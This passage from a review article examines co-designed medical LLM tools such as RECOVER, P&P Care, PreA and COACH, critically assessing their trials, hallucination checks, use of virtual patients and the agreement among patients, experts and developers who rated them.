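The team then tested the system with nine people. Two coordinators, a doctor and a clinical researcher watched a video of the agent and used the dashboard to review a fictional patient with colon cancer, describing their thoughts as they went. The five patients from the interviews joined by video call and talked to a smart speaker placed in front of a researcher's laptop. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, staff gave the dashboard an average of 93.75 and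 patients gave the agent 85.

Watching the system run revealed problems that the written transcripts had not shown. Two staff members noticed that the agent paused before replying, which might confuse patients. A coordinator objected to the word "discussion" on the dashboard, because staff needed to see at a glance whether a colleague or the bot had spoken to the patient. The same coordinator suggested letting patients see their own dashboard and message the doctor's office from it. The clinical researcher wanted a place to record what eventually happened to each patient.

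The pilot also suggested that patients tell a chatbot more than they would report in a phone call or a questionnaire. When they imagined phoning their clinic, many mentioned only the symptoms in the scenario they were given. With a questionnaire they added symptoms of their own, and with the chatbot they added still more. One mentioned low mood and another a fever. Yang and colleagues point out that this gives staff better information but also puts more private details at risk. The order of the tasks may explain part of the effect, because the chatbot seems to have come last, after patients had already thought about their symptoms twice.

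Even after all the revisions, two of the four staff disagreed that the agent's responses posed minimal risk to patients, one of them strongly. Patients were less concerned, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they may not have been aware of the dangers. But someone who remembers being unable to reach a surgeon may also understand the risk of a chatbot and prefer it to getting no answer. The researchers would have to ask patients directly about that trade-off to find out.

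### Patients who changed what a tool was for

Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, asked patients a much wider question. Their European project is developing a tool that predicts cardiovascular risk, to help with decisions such as whether an emergency department patient can safely go home. The tool is not a chatbot, so the findings apply to LLM tools only by analogy.

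Eleven people with heart failure took an online course and attended a webinar on AI. They then met for five in-person sessions over two days, ending with a task to design their own ideal tool. At first they expected to react to something already made, as patients usually do. Once they felt free to design, two groups working separately both turned a tool for clinicians into a tool for patients. They wanted it to consider the whole person as well as test results, describe risk in plain terms with clear next steps, and let people choose how much to learn. Because the prediction concerned their own risk of death, they added emotional safeguards.

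Both groups also wanted the tool to withhold any prediction it could not make reliably. This affects the model as well as the interface, because developers need to estimate how reliable each prediction is and somebody has to choose the cut-off. If the model is least reliable for people who are poorly represented in its data, those people will get no answer most often. That is probably better than a wrong answer, but they would still get less from the tool than everyone else.

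The agreement between the groups is less impressive because they had taken the same course and worked through activities based on the same principles for trustworthy AI, which could have led them to similar views. Some independent support comes from AI4HF, a project on AI for heart failure. Patients it consulted also wanted more than a calculator of their chance of hospitalisation or death, according to a 2025 release on AlphaGalileo, a science news service.

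A patient-facing design also doesn't solve the original problem, because a doctor in the emergency department still has to decide whom to send home and may need the number that the patients did not want to see. The project might need two displays or two tools. Participants warned that one workshop is not enough, and that funding and rules often stop patients' ideas from reaching the final product. When Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues released their results in August 2026, the designs had not yet been fed back into the project.

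### What only an early question can settle

*Critical conversations* recommends that developers decide in advance what is "on the table", a question it takes from Delgado and colleagues. In the heart-failure workshop, this included whom the tool was for. In RECOVER, it included the symptom list, the wording and the colours. The RECOVER patients liked the idea of a chatbot, but like the mothers in Arnstein's example, they were not given alternatives to compare it with. Their main complaint was that clinicians were hard to reach. A nurse's phone line with a guaranteed callback time would also address that, and might have been more popular.

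These choices get harder to change as a project goes on. To account for a patient's life at home, developers need data about it, but they may already have trained the model on hospital tests alone. *Development of a Web-Based Health Care Intervention for Patients With Heart Disease* describes a project that involved people late. Its researchers brought in patients and professionals to adapt an existing platform, and concluded that the workshops had shaped "how" it worked more than "what" it was for. The scope of consultation can also narrow within a single project. The European Society of Cardiology reports that by AI4HF's third round of sessions, patients and clinicians were commenting on a first version of the tool, particularly its visual design. Nieuwenhuys, van Iterson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Co-constructing stories with patients with heart failure to envision future remote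 care* that late involvement is common in remote monitoring generally.

### What five or eleven people cannot show

With only five patients, one person's answer can change the result. Yang and colleagues write that all their patients found the agent at least as easy to understand as their healthcare providers, but the ratings in the same preprint show that one patient found it moderately worse. The patients came from online support groups and the staff through one another's contacts, so neither group is likely to be typical. Some evaluators had also taken part in the earlier research, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge could have made the results more favourable.

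A single session also cannot show whether patients would keep using the agent. In *AI-driven Optimisation of Quality of Recovery (QoR) in Remote Patient Monitoring*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that only 55% of patients at home after surgery completed a daily 15-question recovery survey on more than 14 of the 30 days. A conversation might hold patients' attention better than a survey, or it might just take longer.

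Testing whether a tool improves health requires far more people than asking what it should do. HealthDay's *Remote Perioperative Telemonitoring Beneficial After Cancer Surgery* (2025) describes a comparison of 293 patients, in which those whose nurses telephoned when a wristband or symptom app showed something worrying recovered better than those with surgeon-only care. The monitoring system did not depend on a language model.

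RECOVER may get a test of similar size. TrialX's *REmote Symptom COllection to improVE postopeRative Care* (2026) lists a randomized trial, still recruiting in May 2026, that compares a voice-based monitoring system with a control group. DecenTrialz's entry for the trial gives a target of 281 participants at two sites. As with PreA, the trial could show whether the tool helps patients, but not how much the design sessions contributed. It also admits only people who speak and read English fluently, have constant Wi-Fi and are willing to use the system every day for 40 days, so it will provide little evidence about patients who would stop using the system early.

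## Two chatbots designed with communities in eleven Chinese provinces

A research group centred on Peking Union Medical College in Beijing has worked on a much larger scale than RECOVER, which was developed through conversations with ten people. The group took two chatbots from community workshops to randomized trials with more than 2,000 people each. P&P Care (Population Medicine and Public Health) offers consultations to people in communities with few doctors. PreA, from an overlapping team, interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist. Both run on GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The group credits co-design for much of both chatbots' success.

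### Residents as designers, engineers as patients

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on P&P Care into four phases. In each phase, patients, caregivers and health workers spent time acting as researchers or designers, while researchers acted as patients. This role swap was meant to avoid tokenism. It frees patients to criticise the design and shows engineers how hard it is to describe a pain without medical vocabulary.

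The first phase, "contextual understanding", took place in Beijing in September and October 2024. Twelve patients, eight caregivers, 16 community health workers and eight researchers tried three health chatbots already available in China. People had trouble starting a conversation, steering it, controlling its length and correcting the chatbot's mistakes. Eight of the 12 patients cared more about managing a disease over the long term than about relieving immediate symptoms.

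In the "cocreation" phase, residents led workshops on how the chatbot should work, and researchers turned their requests into technical specifications. The resulting prototype asks and answers questions in simple language. It then offers one to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each, and suggests tests. According to the team's own account, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, an older woman at one of these workshops said she worried less about the AI being wrong than about not knowing how to begin.

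In the next stage, "testing and refinement", researchers asked community members what they would value most if they could design a health chatbot. Two of the answers became scoring criteria: whether the consultation lasted as long as the patient wanted, and whether it was clear and brief. The prototype reached the target of 3.5 out of 5 on every criterion except health awareness, meaning how well users understood their own health needs. The team decided that the chatbot couldn't fix this by itself, so they made video tutorials of 30 seconds or less on starting and ending a conversation, managing the time and choosing what to discuss. Thirty-four of 36 community members wanted to pick the videos they needed instead of watching them in a fixed order, and the team agreed.

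In the last phase, "implementation and evolution", two pilots exposed practical problems. In the first, 12 of 20 patients in Beijing preferred speaking to typing, so the team added live speech recognition. The second involved 50 patients in the other ten provinces. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, people completed only four of ten consultations because the internet connection kept failing. The engineers made the chatbot send shorter replies on slow networks, wait longer before timing out, send text before other data, and store some material on the phone for offline use. In a simulation of a very bad connection, 98.43% of consultations were then completed. The later trial is stronger evidence, because only 31 of its 2,202 participants dropped out because of network problems, and the rate was not much higher in rural areas (1.66%) than in urban ones (1.03%). The rural figure covers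 all types of countryside, though, and the dropout rate may have been higher in mountain villages.

Some of these changes did not need role-play. An ordinary pilot would have revealed the connection problem, which appeared as soon as anyone in the mountains tried the chatbot, and probably the preference for speaking too. The tutorials are a better argument for talking to people early, because someone who is afraid to start a conversation with the chatbot may never appear in the usage logs.

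Involvement was also uneven across the 11 provinces. Li and colleagues held the first workshops in Beijing with 36 community members, and they again mention 36 community members when describing the votes on the tutorials and the attempts to provoke bad answers. People from the other ten provinces seem to have joined mostly at the second pilot, after the main design decisions had been made.

### A trial of the tutorials

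In March 2025, the team recruited people in all 11 provinces, 59% of them from rural areas, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group watched the tutorials before consulting P&P Care about their own health. The other group instead recalled their symptoms before using the same chatbot. Raters read the conversations without knowing which group each person was in, and scored each person's awareness of their health needs from 1 to 5. Among the 2,113 people in the analysis, the average score was 2.95 with the tutorials and 2.34 without.

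This is good evidence that the tutorials changed how people used the chatbot, but it doesn't show that co-design helped, because both groups used a co-designed chatbot. Testing co-design would have required a group using a chatbot, or at least tutorials, that engineers had made without the community. A competent engineer's video on how to start a conversation would quite possibly have worked as well.

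The tutorials taught people how to open, steer and close a conversation, and the raters then judged that conversation. People who had watched the tutorials also had longer exchanges, averaging 1,496 words against 1,222, which gave the raters more text to judge. When participants rated their own awareness, the groups scored nearly the same, 3.79 and 3.72. Li and colleagues see this as a benefit, since the tutorials narrowed the gap between what people thought they understood and what they showed. But it could also mean that people had become better at talking to the chatbot without learning much about their health. The trial ended after one consultation, so it could not show whether anyone remembered the advice or acted on it, and it provides little evidence about the long-term help that most of the patients in the first workshops had wanted.

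The tutorials raised awareness by 0.76 points among people aged 40 or over and by 0.38 among younger people, which supports the older woman's account of what was holding her back. The gain was smaller in rural areas (0.53) than in urban ones (0.73). Li and colleagues suggest that rural participants may have engaged less with the videos, but could not monitor who watched them. The difference might also be partly because the videos addressed difficulties that people in Beijing had described.

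The team considered comparing P&P Care with ordinary care but decided it was impractical because there were too few doctors, and many did not want researchers to record their routine work. Instead, the team collected 110 conversations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine website. Clinicians rated P&P Care with tutorials 4.13 out of 5 for diagnosis, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. This comparison favors the chatbot. The patients were different people with different complaints, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could easily tell the human conversations from the chatbot's. In 39.1% of the clinic recordings, the doctor also examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or taking blood pressure, and much of what doctors learn that way is never said aloud.

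### The claim of 100% hallucination-free output

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Li and colleagues report that P&P Care's output was "100% hallucination-free", first in 1,200 conversations with virtual patients and then throughout the trial's 21,202 conversational turns. That would be extraordinary for any chatbot, especially a small model of that generation.

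The claim depends heavily on how the system checked its replies. Each reply had to pass Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe content, and then SelfCheckGPT, a hallucination detector. If a reply failed, the chatbot wrote another, up to three times, then used a substitute response. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times and estimates how far the answers contradict each other. P&P Care accepted a reply if the average probability of contradiction was below 0.5. This works when the model's errors differ from one answer to the next, but a reply with a wrong dose passes if the model gives that same dose every time.

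The filter also makes the claim partly circular, because users saw only the fallback or replies that had passed the detector. If the automated part of the evaluation used the same detector and threshold, a score of 100% was guaranteed. It would be more informative to know how often a first attempt failed and how often users got the fallback.

Neither tool was an obvious fit for medical conversations in Chinese. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) describes tests on 238 passages, mostly short biographies, written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. *Llama Guard* (2023) warns that nearly all of the filter's training data were in English and that its performance in other languages is not guaranteed.

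Li and colleagues add that people also evaluated the responses. But the rating scales in their article cover qualities such as empathy, clarity and the quality of the diagnosis, and none measures false statements. The diagnosis ratings averaged 4.13 with a standard deviation of 1.15, so a fair number of consultations scored well below 5. A weak diagnosis may not contain a hallucination, but either can harm patients. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the checks found nothing wrong with the replies users saw.

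### How PreA was made

PreA's design involved more people from more places at an earlier stage. In its first refinement cycle, 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from the 11 provinces tried to provoke harmful or biased replies. The developers then revised the chatbot's instructions.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues link several features of their chatbot, PreA, to what people told them. They learned in workshops that ordinary medical records often omit details such as a patient's other illnesses, so PreA's report includes them. Primary care doctors suggested which questions yield the most information, and using their suggestions roughly halved the interview in pilot tests, to less than four minutes. These doctors also wanted PreA to cover several specialties at once, while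 specialists wanted to see the reasoning behind each suggested diagnosis. Most of the changes that Tao and colleagues attribute to a particular group came from doctors, so it is hard to judge how much the 120 patients and caregivers influenced the design.

One community health worker seems to have had a great deal of influence on PreA. The team had planned to fine-tune it on recorded consultations from local clinics, so that it would learn how people there talk about their health. According to the team's account, *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, the health worker warned that if they trained it on old conversations, "you will just teach it our old problems". The team calls this a turning point. In their review of participatory projects, Delgado and colleagues found that stakeholders rarely influence how developers train a model.

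In the second refinement cycle, a language model played virtual patients. The developers generated 600 patient profiles based on real cases, and five clinicians checked that all of them were medically plausible. The model also imitated difficulties that community members had described in the first cycle, such as low health literacy. Each conversation ended when the virtual patient was satisfied or after ten rounds. A panel scored PreA's performance, and any score below 3 out of 5 led to further revision. The developers used 300 of the profiles in this cycle and kept the other 300 for a later experiment.

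### PreA's trial and what Basu makes of it

The trial ran from February to April 2025 at two large teaching hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from a medical assistant, or to see the specialist without it. The analysis covered 2,069 people, about a fifth of whom were caregivers answering for a patient. The developers had stopped changing PreA before the trial began, and nobody who had helped design it took part.

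| Main outcome | PreA alone | Without PreA | Difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes | 1.27 minutes shorter | PreA's own data and hospital records |
| Ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 | 0.55 points higher | Ratings by patients and caregivers |
| Coordination of care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 | 1.96 points higher | Ratings by specialists |

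Patients who used PreA with an assistant's help got much the same results as those who used it alone, so most people in the trial seem to have managed without support.

Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, calls this one of the more rigorous trials of a chatbot for patients, but also finds much to criticise. Basu is a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, and also works for Waymark, which serves patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

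Basu's main objection is that the people giving the ratings could tell who had used PreA. Patients knew whether they had used it. Specialists did not know whether a patient had received help, but they could easily tell a full PreA report from the comparison group's report, which gave only the patient's age and sex. Almost any structured report would look useful next to that. Tao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the ratings agree with the objective measurements, that doctors' notes were similar in all the groups, and that consultations without PreA were about as long as usual. Basu finds these arguments reasonable but insufficient, because patients may have responded to the novelty and the extra attention. That seems right. Shorter consultations show that PreA changed something, but patients could still have felt better understood for reasons other than the report.

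Basu also objects to the percentages. Tao and colleagues report a 113.1% rise in coordination scores, but that figure depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point of 1. If the scale had run from 0 to 4, the same improvement would have been about 268%. The absolute difference of nearly two points is still large.

The reduction in consultation time is the most reliable result because it does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is less clear whether it is good for patients. Four-minute consultations are already short, and Basu points out that the trial did not measure whether diagnoses were right, whether patients had to come back or whether anyone came to harm. PreA also moved some of the work onto patients. Specialists saved 1.27 minutes of conversation but spent about 0.18 minutes more reading, a net saving of just over a minute per patient. Patients spent 3.51 minutes with PreA beforehand,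 so the total time they spent explaining themselves rose from 4.41 to 6.65 minutes. The extra time may have mattered little to the many patients who were already in a waiting room, where the average wait was over half an hour. But an interview on a phone is still an effort for someone who is ill or reads poorly.

Doctors apparently used some of the saved time to see more patients. Those in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. This comparison was not randomized, and Tao and colleagues note that doctors can control their own pace.

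Tao and colleagues were also concerned that doctors might just adopt PreA's suggestions. They trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received PreA reports from the notes of those who had not, and it did little better than chance. They take this as "compelling evidence" that doctors were not copying. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which made copying difficult in any case. Basu replies that failing to detect an influence is weaker evidence than observing when doctors accept, change or reject a suggestion. The result is more puzzling because 72 of the 111 doctors said they found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the doctors already thought, or had effects that the classifier could not detect.

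Missing records make the question harder to settle. PreA's reports agreed with the doctors' notes on about two thirds of diagnoses and disagreed on only a few per cent, but in most of the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare. Basu wants future trials to count how often a chatbot misses something important, invents something or misleads a doctor. A doctor can watch for errors by following the conversation as it happens. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes an American study that did this with 98 patients, who talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. This is practical for 98 people, but doing it routinely would use up the time that PreA is supposed to save.

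Basu doubts that the results will carry over to countries where patients normally see a family doctor first. Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026) reports that a German project using AI to prepare patients for a consultation modestly improved satisfaction and consultation time, but did not study health outcomes. Basu also notes that Tencent, the Chinese technology company, provided computing resources, and that PreA's developers are discussing licences for it. If PreA becomes a closed commercial product, it will be harder for other researchers to test.

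Basu worries most about fairness. Hospitals with few doctors have the most reason to use a tool like PreA, and their patients are often poor. If the tool spreads without safeguards, poorer patients could end up talking mainly to software while richer ones keep their time with a doctor. High-income participants in the trial did not report that doctors were more attentive when they had used PreA. Basu treats this as an early warning, but it could also mean that doctors were already attentive to them. Basu considers co-design the best available defence against such a split, but wants hospitals to monitor fairness after they introduce a tool, because a fair design process doesn't guarantee a fair result.

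### Fine-tuning on local consultations

The group's evidence for co-design itself comes from an experiment before the trial. The team fine-tuned the co-designed PreA's model on transcripts of the recordings that the health worker had warned about. These were 515 consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres in the 11 provinces, with average lengths between 1.5 and 4 minutes. The team then had the original and fine-tuned versions interview the 300 virtual patients they had set aside.

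The fine-tuned version did much worse than the original PreA. On a five-point scale, it averaged 2.47 for diagnosis, compared with 4.67 for the original, 2.21 for ordering tests, compared with 4.23, and 3.86 for taking a history, compared with 4.56. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest tests in 39.3%. It also skipped questions that medical guidelines recommend, and its tone had become unfriendly.

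Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is a more effective strategy than collecting local data. The experiment supports this only partly, because the weaker version was the co-designed chatbot with fine-tuning added, not a chatbot that used local data instead of co-design. They explain that the fine-tuning took priority whenever it conflicted with the co-designed prompts. A doctor's habit of skipping questions could therefore override an instruction to ask them. The table gives the diagnosis scores and shows which versions are missing.

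| | No fine-tuning on local recordings | Fine-tuning on local recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Co-designed prompts | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Prompts written without stakeholders | Not tested | Not tested |

The top row shows that fine-tuning did harm. Measuring what co-design contributed would require comparing the two rows, but the bottom row is empty. The workshops added almost nothing to the diagnoses if two engineers with a set of clinical guidelines could have written prompts that scored 4.6, but they were very valuable if those prompts would have scored 3. The team could test this fairly easily, since it already has the virtual patients and the scoring scale.

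*Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, the team's own account, describes the experiment differently. There, the weaker version is the same base model fine-tuned on local conversations, which could mean that it never had the co-designed prompts. The journal article is more detailed and says it did have them. If it didn't, the two versions would differ in both prompts and training data, and the experiment couldn't show how much of the gap came from good prompts and how much from bad data.

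The harm from fine-tuning is still an important finding, because training a model on local conversations is an obvious way to make it fit local needs. Tao and colleagues attribute the harm to shortcuts that overworked doctors take. Those shortcuts probably explain much of it, but the recordings may also have contributed. They captured only what doctors said, and Tao and colleagues mention that the transcripts contained interruptions and unspoken references to physical examinations. A doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen and writes a prescription may have made a good diagnosis without saying it, and a model trained on the transcript learns to leave the diagnosis out. Basu rightly concludes only that the result is evidence against fine-tuning on raw local conversations, not against fine-tuning on carefully chosen ones. Tao and colleagues also call for a comparison with better data.

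The raters came from PreA's development panel. They did not know which version had produced each report, and they agreed closely with each other. But the developers had already revised PreA until its reports satisfied the same panel on the same kind of scale, so it had been adjusted to these raters' preferences. The fine-tuned version was not revised this way after fine-tuning. That difference cannot easily explain a gap of more than two points, but independent raters would make the result more convincing. The article also describes the panel inconsistently, as two primary care physicians in one place and as two primary care physicians and two senior residents in another.

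### What virtual patients can test

Both projects relied on virtual patients, which are very useful for some purposes. A developer can run the same 300 cases through two versions of a chatbot, which would be impossible with real patients, and can include emergencies without endangering anyone. If a chatbot fails to suggest a test in 39% of cases, that failure is important even though the patients were simulated.

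They also make mistakes. *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, a review of 32 studies, found that virtual patients for training medical students hallucinated at rates between 0.31% and 5%. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) reports that they can also drift out of character or behave unrealistically. Both Chinese teams had clinicians check the profiles beforehand, which helps with the medical facts but not with the model's later responses.

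A more basic problem is that virtual patients are better than real people at consulting a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide where to seek help. Some had an LLM to consult, and the others used whatever they normally would at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the people without an LLM. In many of the conversations the researchers read closely, users had left out important symptoms. Often the model mentioned the right condition but the user didn't include it in their answer.

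Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with simulated ones, who named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. The simulated users' choices were also oddly uniform. The researchers ran ten simulations for each of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and in 26 combinations the simulated users either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. The scenarios in which simulated users named the right condition did not predict those in which real people did. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate patients better, but P&P Care and PreA used virtual patients from the same period.

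Before the P&P Care trial, Li and colleagues tested the tutorials on virtual patients and found that they raised health awareness by 1.25 points. In real people the gain was 0.61, about half as much. The results from virtual patients had suggested that 1,200 participants would be enough, but after looking at the first 500 real ones, Li and colleagues raised the target to 2,000. The gap probably arose because the developers had built the tutorials' content into the virtual patients' instructions, so every virtual patient had absorbed it perfectly. Real people may have skipped a video, misunderstood it or forgotten it by the time the chatbot asked its first question.

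This also affects how much weight to put on PreA's fine-tuning experiment. Virtual patients can reveal that a chatbot has stopped offering diagnoses, because that failure shows in the chatbot's own replies. But they respond to a rude chatbot as patiently as to a polite one unless a developer has told them to take offence, and they don't have to cope with poor phone signal in the mountains.

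## Lifestyle advice for cancer patients, judged by users, experts and developers

A panel of physicians scored PreA's reports while its developers were revising it, and patients might have scored the same reports differently. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of COACH from users, cancer information specialists and developers. COACH writes personal lifestyle advice for users of Healthy Chronos, a Dutch diary app for people living with cancer or its after-effects. QUORUM is the method the researchers devised to evaluate COACH.

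### How COACH writes its advice

Users of Healthy Chronos score their sleep, mood and energy on five-point scales, enter the hours they spend on activities like work, exercise and seeing people, and tick off goals such as resting for at least 30 minutes. They can also ask questions about their diary, such as "How can I sleep better?"

COACH answers questions using retrieval-augmented generation, with the diary added. It converts the question and lifestyle passages from the Dutch cancer information website kanker.nl into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the four passages closest in meaning to the question. It turns up to three weeks of diary entries into a plain-text table and sends the table, the passages and the question to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt explains what each diary column means and which columns matter for common topics such as physical fatigue. It also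 instructs the model to be brief and empathetic, give no medical advice, and keep its analysis of the diary separate from its tips.

Each answer therefore contains two kinds of statement. The first describes a pattern in the user's diary, for instance that they have more energy on days with some exercise. The second, which Ng and colleagues call "contextualisation", connects that pattern to information from kanker.nl. A claim about the diary is true or false for that user, but contextualisation can be medically sound and still not help them.

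### What each group rated

| Judges | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 users, one answer each | Does the answer fit my situation? | 3.90 out of 5 |
| | Will I follow the tips? | 3.90 |
| | Is the tone right? | 4.32 |
| | Is the length right? | 4.16 |
| 6 experts, 50 answers | Is the contextualisation correct? | 4.02 out of 5 |
| | Is the tone right? | 3.73 |
| | Is the length right? | 4.00 |
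| 2 developers, 10 answers | Does the claim agree with the diary? | Yes for 79% of 66 claims |
| | Did the model find the relevant diary columns? | Yes for 97% of 66 claims |
| | Does the advice go beyond the retrieved passages? | Yes for 22% of 31 statements |

The users rated answers to one question about their own diaries, "What is going well and what can be improved?" The experts were information specialists from kanker.nl, and two of them rated each answer. For privacy reasons they couldn't see the diaries, so they judged only whether the contextualisation was correct. The developers, two of the paper's authors, checked the answers statement by statement and settled disagreements by discussion.

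QUORUM averages the scores within each group and shows the three averages side by side, after rescaling the developers' percentages. The users' average is 4.07 and the experts' is 3.92. Ng and colleagues expect a tool that scores about 4 or more with every group to be more likely to help people, but they have not tested that threshold.

Keeping the groups' scores separate is sensible, because popularity with users shouldn't offset false statements. But within each group's average, a high score can still offset a low one. COACH's 97% for finding the right diary columns raises the developers' average, yet finding the right column does a user little good if the model then misreads it. The 97% also covers only claims the model made, so it doesn't reflect any bad week that the model overlooked altogether.

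### Where the groups agreed and disagreed

All three groups were broadly positive, but there was clear disagreement, most of all about language. Users gave the tone their highest mark, and some added that the answers were easy to understand. In about a quarter of their 79 remarks, the experts criticised the tone as condescending, too direct or unsympathetic, and some disliked the exclamation marks and commands. Twenty-two remarks were about the Dutch being too difficult for people who read at a basic level.

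Ng and colleagues suspect that their users were better educated than the people the experts usually deal with. That's plausible, but they collected no demographic data to check it. The six experts also barely agreed with each other about tone, so their average rating for it reflects personal taste more than professional judgement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.15 for tone, 0.27 for length and 0.60 for correctness.

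Even on correctness, individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.75 to 4.88. Ng and colleagues attribute this to some experts being stricter. But the two lowest averages came from experts who rated 12 answers each, and if both rated the same 12, those answers may simply have been worse.

Errors about the diary are more serious. The developers found that 21% of the claims did not match the diary, or about 14 false claims in ten answers. Usually the model had overgeneralised from a weak pattern, and sometimes it reported a pattern that did not exist. Neither the users' nor the experts' ratings reflected these errors. Ng and colleagues suggest that each group's background and biases affect how sensitive it is to errors. A simpler explanation for the experts is that they had no diaries to check the claims against.

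The users had their diaries, but in the survey they judged whether the answer fitted their situation, not whether each claim was true. People also tend not to check fluent statements that match what they already believe. A future version could show each claim next to the diary entries it was based on and prompt the user to mark the claim right or wrong.

The developers' figures are less certain than they look. Their agreement was 85% on claims that matched the diary and 48% on claims that didn't, partly because it is hard to judge when a claim that something happens "often" is false. They also found no harmful advice, but they checked only 31 statements. If 9% of COACH's advice were harmful, a random sample of 31 statements would contain none about one time in twenty.

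### One piece of advice, three verdicts

One user received an answer that recommended seeking help from friends and family. This user found social activities tiring and felt they increased the burden on other people, so the answer recommended more of what the user was trying to avoid. Ng and colleagues don't report whether an expert rated the same answer, but it could have scored well with everyone else on QUORUM's questions.

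An expert judging whether the advice is correct might give it 5 out of 5, because turning to friends and family is reasonable for many people with cancer and the expert would see nothing showing that this person finds company exhausting. A developer would check whether the advice came from one of the four retrieved passages. The answer could pass that check, and everything it says about the diary could also be true, but the user might still give it 2 out of 5 for how well it fits them.

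None of these judges would be wrong, so the team should change how the tool uses its data rather than try to decide whose score to believe. The diary records both social activities and energy, so the model could check whether the user tends to be more tired after seeing people, or ask before recommending company.

The developers and experts also disagreed about added examples. Suppose kanker.nl recommends protein-rich food and COACH adds nuts and yoghurt. The developers counted such examples as hallucinations because they weren't in the retrieved passages. When they stopped counting them, the hallucination rate fell from 22% to 11%. But the experts complained that phrases like "listen to your own body" were too vague without examples. Banning unsourced examples would therefore improve the developers' score but make the advice worse by the experts' standards. It would be better to have the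 experts check the examples, or to add approved ones to the website.

### Parents and cardiologists on the same summaries

The three groups in the COACH study rated different samples of answers, so some of their disagreement could come from differences between the answers. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, avoided this by giving cardiologists and parents the same texts. They had GPT-4o mini read the notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit in California and summarise, in six to eight sentences, what had changed from one day to the next. Two paediatric cardiologists and two parents of heart patients, from a pool of eight cardiologists and ten parents, read each summary alongside the original notes. None of the parents had a medical background.

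| Question (scored from 1 to 4) | Parents | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.25 to 3.36 on three questions | 2.97 on one question |
| Readability | 3.36 | Not asked |
| Accuracy | Not asked | 3.19 |
| Completeness | Not asked | 3.04 |
| No need for revision | Not asked | 2.96 |

The difference in helpfulness was statistically significant (P = .007), though the test did not account for the same people rating several summaries. The two groups also answered different questions, since parents rated how helpful the summary would be to them if their own child were in hospital, while physicians rated how helpful it would be to a patient's family. The physicians were therefore predicting what parents would think, which adds little if parents can be asked directly.

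Han and colleagues conclude that evaluations without parents may underestimate the value of such summaries. They may be right, but parents could also overestimate it. A parent without medical training may not notice that a summary leaves out a worrying blood result, and can find the summary very helpful for that reason. To find out which is happening, the researchers would have to check whether parents also liked the summaries that physicians marked as incomplete, but they don't report this. They write that physicians judged accuracy less favourably than parents did, but only the physicians rated accuracy.

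The readability score should be treated with similar caution. The prompt asked for text at a US sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, but a standard formula put the summaries at grade 10.6. The parents still found them easy to read, but some came from a parents' advocacy group, and the parents overall were more comfortable with LLMs than the physicians were. They were also reading about other people's children, and a parent reading about their own child at the bedside may take in much less.

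### Three rounds with physicians before patients were asked

In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) wanted to help patients who see their laboratory results online before a doctor has explained them. They had GPT-4o write questions for these patients to take to an appointment, using anonymised records of older people with conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. Three family physicians rated the questions in three rounds. They judged, yes or no, whether each question was clearly phrased and clinically valid. They also rated on a five-point scale how likely it was to come up in primary care, how much it mattered to the patient's health, and how willing they would be to answer it.

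| Round | Prompt | Physicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four questions for every laboratory test, ranked by urgency | 96.8% clear and 90.5% valid |
| 2 | Only 37 tests, with a focus on abnormal results; links to the patient's diagnoses and medicines; sixth-grade language; 20 questions at most | 100% clear and valid for the same three patients; likelihood of coming up rose from 3.98 to 4.41 |
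| 3 | Examples of well-rated and badly rated questions; step-by-step instructions; a fixed format | No significant change from round 2 |

The changes before round 2 came from the physicians' ratings and interviews. The physicians had noticed, for example, that one question wrongly connected insulin with thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. For the same 78-year-old man, round 1 produced a general question about symptoms of worsening kidney function. The round 2 question was whether his medicines should change because of his low kidney result.

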